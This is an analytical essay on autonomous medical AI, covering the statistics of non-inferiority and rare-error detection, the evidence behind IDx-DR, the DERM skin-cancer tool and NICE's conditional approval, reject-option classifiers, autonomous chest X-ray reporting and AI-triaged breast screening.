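When a clinician reviews an advisory system's output and disagrees with it, the hospital learns of a possible error. An automated system's decisions get no such review, so its accuracy could decline unnoticed for months, until patients came back with advanced disease. To notice a decline earlier, the hospital needs specialists to examine a sample of the cases the system cleared.

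Abramoff, Tobey and Char expect the creator of an autonomous system to assume medical liability for its mistakes, and they made this one of their rules for evaluating such systems. Their other rules concern patient outcomes, the system's design, its validation, the reference standard and the use of patients' data. The maker of the first autonomous eye test accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional.

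Adding a human reviewer to DERM, the skin cancer tool introduced earlier, changes both the chance of missing a cancer and who is liable if one is missed. According to the white paper, Skin Analytics' insurance would cover decisions that the AI makes without human review, while a contracted dermatologist who reviews a case is accountable for that decision.

### How many cases are enough?

The usual argument for letting an AI act alone is that it is no worse than the clinicians it would replace. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because a study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one.

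A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the AI. Before seeing any results, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of performance they would accept. For sensitivity, the AI passes only if

lower 95% confidence limit of (AI sensitivity − clinicians' sensitivity) > −margin

Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and that clinicians find 90% of cancers and the AI 88%. If each result comes from a separate group of 1,000 cancers, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.7 to +0.7 points and the AI passes. With 200 cancers in each group, the interval runs from −8.1 to +4.1. The observed difference is still 2 points, but the AI fails because the interval includes losses larger than 5 points.

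Choosing the margin means judging how much added harm to patients is acceptable. A margin of 5 points means accepting up to five more missed cancers in every 100 cancers, and a hospital might tolerate that for a slow-growing cancer but not for melanoma. Margins can also add up if each new product only has to come within 5 points of the one before, so a later product could perform well below the original clinicians.

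Passing such a test says little about errors too rare to appear in the study. If an error occurs at a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record can't exclude:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A system that makes no serious errors in 300 cases could still make one in every 100. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To exclude a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a study needs 3,000 cases without an error, or about 4,700 cases if one error occurs.

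The rule is easy to misapply because *n* has to count the right kind of case. If an AI clears 3,000 patients and none has melanoma, probably fewer than one in 1,000 of the patients it clears have melanoma. To show that the AI misses fewer than one in 1,000 melanomas, a study would instead need 3,000 melanomas, all of them detected. If 2.5% of referred lesions are melanomas, that study would have to examine about 120,000 lesions. The cases must also resemble those the system will be used on.

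### The first autonomous eye test

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, detects diabetic retinopathy and was the first system to go through such an evaluation and receive authorisation from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. The disease suited the purpose because it damages the retina before patients notice anything, treatment works best early, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had their eyes examined as often as recommended.

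Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff photographed their eyes after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded them to provide the reference standard. The system had to exceed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for disease that was more than mild. The researchers had discussed these fixed thresholds with the FDA, and used them instead of comparing the system with a group of clinicians.

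The system flagged 173 of the 198 people who had such disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, and both estimates exceeded the required minimums. But the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial doesn't exclude a true sensitivity below 85%. Earlier studies that used the same grading standard had found sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% for ophthalmologists.

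An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% in a laboratory study. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to a reference standard based on better images, less experienced staff taking the photographs for the AI, and a less selected group of patients. All of these are part of real use, which is a good reason to require more than laboratory results before letting a system act alone.

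In the trial, whether the software clears the 85% bar also depends on what a clinic does when the software can't read a patient's photographs. Of 852 people with a completed reference grading, 33 (4%) got no answer from the AI because their photographs weren't good enough, and ten of them had more than mild disease. If a clinic sends all 33 to an eye specialist, 183 of the 208 people with more than mild disease reach one, or 88%. If it sends them home, the figure falls to 83%.

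Another 40 people had no completed reference grading. In the worst case, with the AI wrong about all of them, sensitivity would fall to 80.7%. The researchers report that this would still have ruled out the trial's separate limit for an inferior system. Of the 73 people they couldn't analyse for either reason, 48% had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of everyone else.

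The system caught all 16 cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form of the disease. This is reassuring, but 16 cases are too few to rule out a true miss rate of about one in six.

A specialist examining the same eyes might have found something other than retinopathy. The system didn't flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. The trial didn't count these as errors because the system looks only for diabetic eye disease, but they would matter if a patient took a clear result to mean healthy eyes and stopped seeing an optometrist. Someone who was getting no eye examinations would still benefit from the test.

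Newer products are more practical than the first one. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of AEYE-DS, which needs only one photograph of each eye and works with a handheld camera. Sensitivity was 92–93%, specificity was 89–94%, and the system could read the images of more than 99% of participants. In the main trial, the lower confidence limits for sensitivity (83.3%) and specificity (88.2%) exceeded the preset goals of 82% and 87%. This is a stricter standard than the one met in 2018, though the sensitivity goal was lower. Most of the researchers work for the product's maker.

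The maker of IDx-DR has also moved to a handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a preregistered study of IDx-DR's successor, LumineticsGo, at eight primary care sites. The FDA gave input on the study's endpoints and statistics.

Authorisation hasn't made autonomous eye tests common. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say the first two authorised systems, IDx-DR and EyeArt, do under 0.1% of US screenings, even though insurers will pay for them. They blame slow photography, desktop cameras that staff can't carry and the need to dilate many patients' pupils. These systems compete with their own, and the maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system. Both figures could be right if most of those clinics test few people.

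### DERM with and without a second read

A missed skin cancer can kill, so DERM is a harder case than an eye test that patients repeat every year. Trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone through a magnifying lens. DERM then assigns a diagnosis, choosing the most dangerous if the lesion's features fit more than one. If the diagnosis is cancer or pre-cancer, the images go to an NHS dermatologist. When DERM acts alone, a benign diagnosis ends the urgent referral, and the patient is told what changes to watch for. When there is a second read, a clinician reviews the cases DERM labels benign before any patient is discharged.

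Early sites gave every benign case a second read. West Middlesex University Hospital (2025) announced in July 2025 that DERM would discharge patients there without a dermatologist's input. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that the system will go live in all 18 of the region's hospital trusts from autumn 2026, extending it to another 9 million people. Twenty-five English trusts already use it. Skin Analytics expects the region to be able to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment.

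Stanciuc also repeats a comparison that makes DERM look clearly better than dermatologists, although the two figures come from very different evidence. According to the 2024 white paper, DERM is right 99.8% of the time when it rules out melanoma (its negative predictive value), compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who see patients face to face.

### Where the 99.8% and the 98.9% come from

DERM's figure comes from 33,693 lesions that it assessed at NHS sites between April 2022 and January 2024. Of the 835 melanomas among them, DERM labelled 776 as melanoma and 59 as something else. In total, it gave 26,944 lesions a label other than melanoma, and 26,885 of those (99.8%) weren't melanomas.

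A program that ruled out melanoma in every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time, because only 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas. That leaves only 2.5 percentage points to separate DERM, dermatologists and no examination at all. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas detected, avoids this problem because a program that cleared everyone would score zero. DERM's sensitivity was 92.9%.

The dermatologists' figure comes from published studies of face-to-face diagnosis. Edge Health found 19, with a pooled negative predictive value of 98.0%. Melanoma was much more common in those studies, at 8.1%, than among DERM's patients, which lowers the negative predictive value. For a fairer comparison, the white paper used only the two studies in which melanoma was about as common as among DERM's patients. Dermatologists in those two studies missed 13 of the 47 melanomas.

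That is a sensitivity of 72%, well below the 87% that the white paper reports for all 19 studies. Matching on prevalence left an unusually weak group of dermatologists. A better method is to take the sensitivity and specificity from all 19 studies and calculate what the negative predictive value would be if 2.5% of lesions were melanomas:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative predictive value |
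|---|---|---|---|
| DERM | 92.9% | 81.8% | 99.8% |
| Dermatologists, two selected studies | 72% | 67% | 98.9% |
| Dermatologists, all 19 studies, recalculated at 2.5% prevalence | 86.8% | 82.4% | 99.6% |
| Clearing everyone | 0% | 100% | 97.5% |

The recalculation shrinks DERM's advantage from 0.9 points to about 0.2. This estimate is still rough because the studies were mostly small and old, and their patients differed. In the largest, an Italian study from 2000 with 3,372 lesions, dermatologists detected 92.7% of melanomas, almost the same as DERM. Dermatologists who worked from images, which is closest to how DERM works, had a pooled sensitivity of 92.2%. The evidence supports a claim that DERM detects melanoma about as well as dermatologists, but not that it is clearly better.

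The white paper suggests a negative predictive value of 99% as the safety standard for AI in this role. A system that assessed the same patients as DERM and correctly cleared as many of them could miss 271 of the 835 melanomas, almost a third, and still meet that standard. The white paper also advises hospitals to look at sensitivity, but a standard that permits so many misses shouldn't be the main one.

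The 99.8% covers every lesion that DERM did not label as melanoma, including those it labelled as other cancers and referred to a dermatologist. It therefore doesn't describe the patients whom DERM would send home. Nineteen of the 59 missed melanomas were among the referred lesions, so a specialist would have reviewed them anyway. The other 40 were labelled benign. Counting only those 40 as misses raises sensitivity to 95.2%. But the discharged group is also smaller than the group behind the 99.8%. Other results in the white paper imply that DERM labelled at most 19,851 lesions benign, so at least one in 500 of those was a melanoma, and at least one in 340 was either a melanoma or a squamous cell carcinoma, another potentially dangerous skin cancer.

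Of the 40 melanomas labelled benign, 25 had not yet grown into the deeper skin, and one was nodular. University Hospitals Birmingham supplied only a third of the lesions but accounted for 23 of the 40 melanomas. The white paper couldn't identify the cause. Birmingham's referrals from other specialists might explain the difference, but a hospital about to adopt DERM would want to know whether its own patients resemble Birmingham's.

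More recent figures are better. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues analysed cases seen between December 2023 and November 2025, including 1,889 melanomas. DERM detected 96.9% of all melanomas and 98.1% of invasive ones. Its negative predictive value for all skin cancers was 99.5%, compared with the 89% that clearing every lesion would have achieved, since about 11% of lesions with a known outcome were cancers. All the researchers work for Skin Analytics, and 22.5% of the lesions that DERM assessed had no confirmed outcome.

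Both sets of DERM results share a weakness. Most benign-looking lesions are never biopsied, so the researchers rely on a dermatologist's diagnosis as the reference standard. McLauchlan and colleagues had a dermatologist review every lesion, not only the suspicious ones. But if DERM and the dermatologist both mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole, the melanoma counts as a correct clearance. The larger of the two studies behind the 98.9% included only biopsied lesions. Its dermatologists faced a harder test because a pathologist could detect every miss.

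### What the second readers changed

At four NHS sites, dermatologists acting as second readers overturned 36% of the discharges that DERM proposed, or 754 cases, according to *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a summary by the regional health research body NIHR ARC KSS. The hospitals' own dermatologists reviewed those cases and discharged 307 of them after all. Seven of the 754 were cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread.

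These figures imply about 2,100 proposed discharges. The second read found one cancer for every 300 proposed discharges and overturned about 108 discharges per cancer found. At the company's price of £17 a review, the fees come to roughly £5,000 per cancer found, excluding the cost of further care for the 447 patients whom the hospitals didn't discharge.

Seven cancers, most of them low-risk, are weak evidence for keeping the second read, but they don't settle whether it is needed for melanoma. If one in 500 lesions labelled benign is a melanoma, 2,100 proposed discharges would include about four, too few to show how reliably reviewers catch melanomas.

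The evaluation also can't show how many cancers the second readers missed. It found no evidence of wrong discharges among patients who came back within six months. But the white paper identified 24 lesions that brought patients back, on average 16 months later, after assessment by DERM and discharge by a dermatologist. They included a melanoma, four squamous cell carcinomas and six basal cell carcinomas. Some of these may have become cancerous in the meantime. Even so, six months is too short to catch many of the returns.

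NICE's assessors estimated that a second read would raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which means reviewers would catch three of every five cancers that DERM cleared. Reviewers would also cancel more than a third of its correct discharges. At two trusts that NICE looked at, they overturned 40–50% of all proposed discharges, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. The reviewers may have been cautious because they would be responsible for a missed cancer but not for an unnecessary appointment, or because they had only images to go on.

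A second read therefore makes DERM safer but removes much of the reason to buy it. In its draft guidance, NICE worried about missed cancers if DERM acted alone, but doubted that DERM with a second read would free up any staff. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, estimates in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that dropping the second read would save a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000.

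### Why NICE changed its recommendation

NICE's committee had two studies that compared DERM directly with dermatologists. In one, DERM detected 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from images detected 97.0%. In the other, DERM detected 96.0% and dermatologists seeing patients face to face detected 93.8%. Neither study tested for equivalence, so the committee couldn't be certain that DERM matched the dermatologists. But it noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive.

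That is a much weaker finding than non-inferiority. The percentages in the first study are consistent with DERM detecting 63 of 67 cancers and the dermatologists detecting 65. A rough calculation that treats these as separate groups puts DERM's sensitivity between 10 percentage points below the dermatologists' and 4 points above, so DERM would have failed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin.

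How well DERM cleared healthy patients relative to dermatologists also depended on the comparison. When the dermatologists worked from images, specificity was nearly the same, at 73.3% for DERM and 71.9% for the dermatologists. In the face-to-face study, it was 45.0% for DERM and 77.4% for the dermatologists. Each false alarm takes up dermatologists' time that DERM was supposed to save.

The committee had other doubts about whether DERM would save time. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway aren't eligible for DERM, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palms, soles or nails. DERM also can't diagnose most skin conditions that aren't cancer. A patient with an inflammatory disease might therefore move from the urgent queue to the routine one, when a dermatologist could have diagnosed and treated the disease at the first appointment.

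The committee at first recommended more research. Objectors then argued that NICE hadn't followed its own process for early assessments, and a resolution panel agreed. Under that process, the committee should have weighed the likely benefits and the views of users, and asked whether safeguards could make DERM safe to use while more data came in. The panel concluded from the committee's own findings that DERM met those conditions, and NICE changed the recommendation to conditional use for three years. The change didn't depend on a new trial showing that DERM was as accurate as a dermatologist. NICE wants that comparison, among other evidence, by the end of the three years, and can withdraw the guidance if the company doesn't produce it.

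### Darker skin and the move to autonomous use

In advice that Skin Analytics dates to December 2025, NHS England recommends that hospitals consider starting with a second read and then move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Patients should give informed consent before DERM analyses their images. For people with black or brown skin, a second read should continue throughout the three years.

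This exception reflects a lack of data, not a known failure. The white paper covers 976 lesions on the two darkest skin types, and DERM missed no melanomas among them, for a negative predictive value of 100%. But melanoma is rare in people with dark skin, so almost any system would score close to 100%. The number of melanomas in the sample matters more. If there had been three and DERM had caught them all, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 37%. NICE's committee thought the available data encouraging but too limited.

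DERM's exclusions also affect people unequally. NICE reports that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM can't assess. Patients with these lesions normally go straight to a dermatologist, which is safe, but they don't benefit from faster triage. Human review is an imperfect safeguard too. Skin Analytics told NICE that clinicians are less accurate on darker skin. Its platform can automatically send patients with the two darkest skin types to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them. The company estimates that this affects 2–4% of patients.

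For everyone else, NHS England gives no number for "local confidence". A trial period with second reads can show whether staff take good photographs and keep ineligible lesions out of the system, but it can't show much about rare errors. If a hospital reviews 1,000 proposed discharges and finds no melanoma, the rule of three excludes only rates above about three in 1,000, which is higher than the minimum of one in 500 implied by the white paper's figures. For rare errors, a hospital has to rely on national data and on monitoring after the second read ends.

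For that monitoring, the white paper describes a check every few months in which specialists would fully examine a sample of about 660 lesions that DERM had labelled benign. A sample of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in negative predictive value from 99.8% to 99%. In simulations, a sudden fall to 98% took an average of 109 days to detect with checks every three months and 280 days with checks every six months.

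A fall from 99.8% to 99% means that five times as many cleared lesions are melanomas. If the number doubled instead, a hospital would need a sample of 5,000 to 6,000 lesions to have the same chance of noticing the change. Few hospitals could examine that many patients whom DERM was supposed to spare an appointment, so most would have to pool their results. Monitoring would also have to start again for a product that uses a different kind of image. Results from photographs taken through a magnifying lens can't establish the accuracy of DERM Zero, the smartphone version that Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June.

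## What does a "maybe" output change?

A system that has to decide every case makes many of its mistakes where the evidence is unclear. If it can defer those cases to a person, it can be much more accurate on the rest. But deferring cases lowers its coverage, the share of cases it decides alone, and takes up clinicians' time that the system was supposed to save.

### Two thresholds

A single threshold divides a classifier's scores into "yes" and "no". A second one makes room for "maybe" between them. The imaginary skin classifier from earlier saw 1,000 patients, 50 of them with cancer. At its original threshold it missed five cancers, and at the lower one it missed one. Suppose that 40 lesions have very high scores, and that 30 of these are cancers. The classifier could book biopsies for those 40, clear everything below one of the two earlier thresholds, and send whatever lies in between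 to a dermatologist:

| Rule | Settled alone | Cancers missed | Needless biopsies | Sent to a dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, no "maybe" | 1,000 | 5 | 190 | 0 |
| Narrow "maybe" band | 805 | 5 | 10 | 195 |
| Wide "maybe" band | 611 | 1 | 10 | 389 |

The narrow band cuts the classifier's own errors from 195 to 15. Widening it requires another 194 reviews and prevents four more people with cancer from being sent home. But the error rate on the cases the classifier settles alone only falls from 1.9% to 1.8%, because most of the errors are needless biopsies. A hospital that tracked only that rate would see little reason to widen the band.

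An error-reject curve plots the error rate against the share of cases deferred, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes it as a common way to show how such a system performs. The hospital still has to pick a point on the curve, and *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes the options. A hospital with enough dermatologists for 200 reviews per 1,000 patients could fix coverage at 80% and minimize errors. It could instead set a maximum error rate and accept the resulting coverage, or assign a penalty to each kind of mistake and to each review.

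### Chow's rule

The cost approach goes back to Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. It defers a case to a person when the expected cost of the machine's best answer is higher than the cost of asking the person.

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule for a yes/no decision in which both kinds of error cost the same. Let an error cost 1 and a review cost *c*, which is less than 0.5. If *p* is the probability of disease, a "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − *p* and a "no" is wrong with probability *p*. The rule is therefore:

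- "yes" if *p* > 1 − *c*
- "no" if *p* < *c*
- "maybe" otherwise

If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the system answers "yes" above 80%, "no" below 20%, and defers everything else.

Those thresholds would be absurd for skin cancer, because nobody would send home a patient with a 19% chance of melanoma. A missed cancer costs far more than a needless biopsy, so the two errors need separate costs. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a missed cancer costs 1,000, a needless biopsy 20 and a dermatologist's review 5. The expected cost of clearing a lesion is then 1,000 × *p*, and the expected cost of a biopsy is 20 × (1 − *p*):

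| Probability of cancer | Clear | Biopsy | Review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3 | 19.9 | 5 | Clear |
| 2% | 20 | 19.6 | 5 | Review |
| 90% | 900 | 2 | 5 | Biopsy |

Clearing a lesion has the lowest expected loss when 1,000 × *p* is below 5, so when *p* is below 0.5%. A biopsy has the lowest when 20 × (1 − *p*) is below 5, so when *p* is above 75%. If the hospital decided that a missed cancer was twice as bad, the lower threshold would halve to 0.25%. If a review carried the same loss as a needless biopsy, the "maybe" band would disappear, and biopsying every lesion with more than about a 2% chance of cancer would minimize expected loss.

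Many medical products use only the lower threshold. With DERM, for example, both "yes" and "maybe" lead to a dermatologist.

### Deferred cases are harder

This calculation gives every review the same fixed penalty and treats its answer as correct. Reviewers make mistakes, though, probably more often on the cases a classifier defers.

In the wide band above, the dermatologist receives 389 patients, 19 of whom have cancer. Suppose that the same dermatologist would find 45 of the 50 cancers, or 90%, if they saw all 1,000 patients. If they also found 90% of the cancers among the 389, they would miss about two of the 19. Adding the one cancer that the classifier misses gives three missed cancers, compared with five if the dermatologist saw everyone.

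But the classifier has already taken out 30 of the most obvious cancers. If all five that the dermatologist would have missed are among the 19 left, the dermatologist finds only 74% of them. The total is then six missed cancers, one more than without the classifier. The true figure depends on whether the same lesions are hard for both people and software. Jia and colleagues point out that their errors often differ, since image noise that people would ignore can mislead an AI, while an AI can detect signs of cancer too faint for people to see. A hospital can find out only by measuring its clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases.

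Reviewers' mistakes also change where the lower threshold should be. If the dermatologist misses 40% of the cancers near that threshold, a review prevents only 60% of the harm from clearing them. Clearing a patient is then better than a review up to a cancer probability of 5 ÷ (0.6 × 1,000), or 0.83%, instead of 0.5%. A weaker reviewer therefore justifies sending more patients home without a review, even though that is uncomfortable.

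Deferral may also change the reviewers. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, warn that radiologists who no longer see the easy normal films would face a more tiring list with more room for error. Regularly seeing normal films also helps radiologists stay confident in calling a film normal, and without that exposure their threshold for doing so could drift. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal films back in, which would slightly reduce the saving.

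### When the score is wrong

Chow's rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 2% of the lesions that score 2% should be cancers. To test this, researchers group cases by score and compare the predicted number of cancers with the actual number. If 10,000 cleared lesions have an average score of 0.2%, about 20 should be cancers. If 60 are, the scores understate the risk threefold. If the same is true at the threshold, a lesion that scores 0.5% has a 1.5% chance of being cancer, and the system is clearing patients whom Chow's rule would send for review if the scores were accurate.

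*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Charoenphakdee and colleagues do not estimate the probability, because the decision depends only on whether it is above or below each threshold. They train one classifier for the lower threshold and another for the upper one. This is an easier problem, but in medicine the lower threshold may be a fraction of 1%, and even a large set of training images contains few cancers among cases with probabilities that low.

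Neural networks are often overconfident, according to Jia and colleagues, and researchers don't agree on the best way to calculate a confidence score. But right answers tend to have higher scores than wrong ones, so ranking cases by score can be useful even when the probabilities are not, provided the developers set the thresholds from results on real patients.

A score that is calibrated in one clinic can be badly wrong in another. Suppose the imaginary classifier is calibrated for a clinic where 5% of patients have cancer, and a hospital moves it to a specialist clinic where 20% do. If the lesions otherwise look the same, a patient who scores 0.5% now has a risk of about 2.3%. The software would keep clearing those patients unless somebody recalibrated it.

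Calibration on ordinary patients is also weak evidence of how a system will handle unfamiliar inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. A mole that looks half like a melanoma is ambiguous, and its score should fall between the thresholds. A photograph of a rash is novel to software trained only on moles, and its score could fall anywhere, including far below the lower threshold. The two thresholds can't catch a score that low, so the system needs a separate check on whether the input resembles its training data. Adversarial testing can show how well that check works.

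### Reporting normal chest X-rays alone

Chest X-rays suit partial automation because they are numerous and many are normal. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial product on films from 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Three chest radiologists provided the reference standard and judged 1,100 of the films abnormal. The AI labelled a film normal only when its confidence was high, and left the rest for a radiologist.

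The AI flagged 99.1% of the abnormal films and all but one of the 617 with critical findings. In their original reports, the radiologists had identified 72.3% of the abnormal films and 93.5% of the critical ones. The AI missed so few because it cleared few films as normal. It correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal films, which is 28% of them but only 7.8% of all films.

It also cleared ten abnormal films, so about one in 13 of the films it would have reported as normal was abnormal. Its sensitivity could still be 99.1% because nearly three-quarters of these patients had an abnormal film. Part of the radiologists' apparent shortfall may be harmless, since a radiologist can see an old scar and decide it isn't worth mentioning.

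Plesner's group dealt with that problem in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). This time the radiologists who set the reference standard counted films with only minor, predefined changes as "unremarkable", and treated those as safe to clear. Of 1,961 patients, 730 had unremarkable films and 1,231 had remarkable ones. The researchers then varied the threshold. The numbers of missed films come from HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*, and the last column follows from the others:

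| AI sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films cleared by mistake | Share of all films cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 24 | 21% |

Further down the table, the system clears fewer extra films for each extra miss. Relaxing sensitivity from 99.9% to 99% clears 165 more unremarkable films for 11 more misses, or 15 for each miss. Relaxing it further to 98% clears only 41 more for another 12 misses, or about three for each. One of those 12 misses was a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had spotted it and sent the patient for a CT scan.

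The top row shows one miss in 1,231 films, which is compatible with a true miss rate nearly five times as high. The researchers also measured sensitivity on the same films they used to find each threshold, so another hospital using the same threshold could get a different result.

The study's most important comparison set the AI to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, 87.2%. Each then missed 158 remarkable films. A radiologist who didn't know whether the AI or the report had made the mistake graded how serious each one was:

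| Seriousness of the miss | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) |
| Clinically significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) |

A miss was critical if the grader would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked whether somebody had already acted on the finding, or asked in the report for another scan. The AI made almost twice as many critical misses, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner attributes this to radiologists interpreting a film in light of the patient's situation, which the AI does not do. He concludes that an AI that reports normal films on its own "has to be more sensitive than the radiologist" to keep care from getting worse.

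In the study, the AI's critical misses fell to the radiologists' level only once its sensitivity reached 95.4%. At that point it missed about 57 films in total, roughly a third of the radiologists' 158. That ratio is for this product and these patients, and its exact value is uncertain because one radiologist did all the grading and the study looked back at old films. The researchers want a trial in live practice before hospitals adopt any of these thresholds widely.

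### Why coverage varies so much

Coverage in other studies ranges from 15.0% to 99.8% of films. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 of these studies and found that patient type explained most of the differences in accuracy. Films from screening programmes are easier to clear because most of the people screened are healthy, whereas hospitals see many sick people.

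The study with the highest coverage used about a million films from India, of which only 0.3% were abnormal. The AI decided 99.8% of the films on its own but missed a third of the abnormal ones (1,011 of 3,033). Abnormal films were so rare that they still made up only one in 1,000 of the films it cleared, compared with one in 13 in the Danish study of 2023.

Only two of the 11 studies followed films as they came in. The larger one, from Moscow, covered 575,549 preventive examinations. The AI cleared 54.8% of them on its own, and about one in 1,100 of those was abnormal. Vasilev and colleagues list no false alarms for this study, with 45% of films counted as abnormal, although they put the usual prevalence of abnormalities in chest X-rays at 1% to 20%. Many films were probably counted as abnormal only because the AI had referred them, so the perfect specificity isn't believable.

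Vasilev, who also led the Moscow study, and his colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice. The evidence for that is thin in hospitals, where the review's average specificity was about 70% and most of the studies used stored films. Nash and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a normal film doesn't always end the investigation, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan. In the United Kingdom the question is theoretical for now, because the rules on medical radiation require a person to sign off each report.

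### What clinicians do when the AI defers

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of deferral by simulation. They collect the AI's answers and clinicians' unaided answers to the same cases, then combine them, using the clinician's answer wherever the AI would have deferred. This assumes that a clinician who is told that the AI has deferred will decide as they would have without the AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each judged nine real cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease called COPD, or any combination of these. The clinicians handled three cases without AI. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw the AI's score for every condition. The rest saw the message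 "the model defers to you" in place of scores that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, nearly all of which were wrong. The results below cover only the conditions with such scores:

| | No AI | Score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

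Hiding the bad scores removed almost all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but many may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily as explanations for the patient's illness. The researchers note that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure.

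Experience with decision support tools might help. Deferral raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one, compared with 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

The experiment probably makes deferral look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, which no real system could do. But it may also make deferral look worse. The AI showed scores for some conditions and not others, and that contrast may be what misled people. A chest X-ray system that defers on a whole film without comment leaves less to misread. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a conservation task, in which the AI showed either everything or nothing, and deferral did reduce the harm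 from wrong advice.

### One reader, two readers or none

There is evidence from live care in breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the intervention group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and it also marked suspicious areas for them. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

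The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening result and the next round. Some are cancers that the readers missed, and others grew after the screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the AI group narrowly passed that non-inferiority test.

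Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which makes it less likely that the gain came just from detecting more cancers that would never have caused harm. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89.

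These are strong results for a workflow where a radiologist still looks at every scan. When the AI rated a scan "low risk", one radiologist read it instead of two, so MASAI can't show what would happen if nobody did. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of marking suspicious areas.

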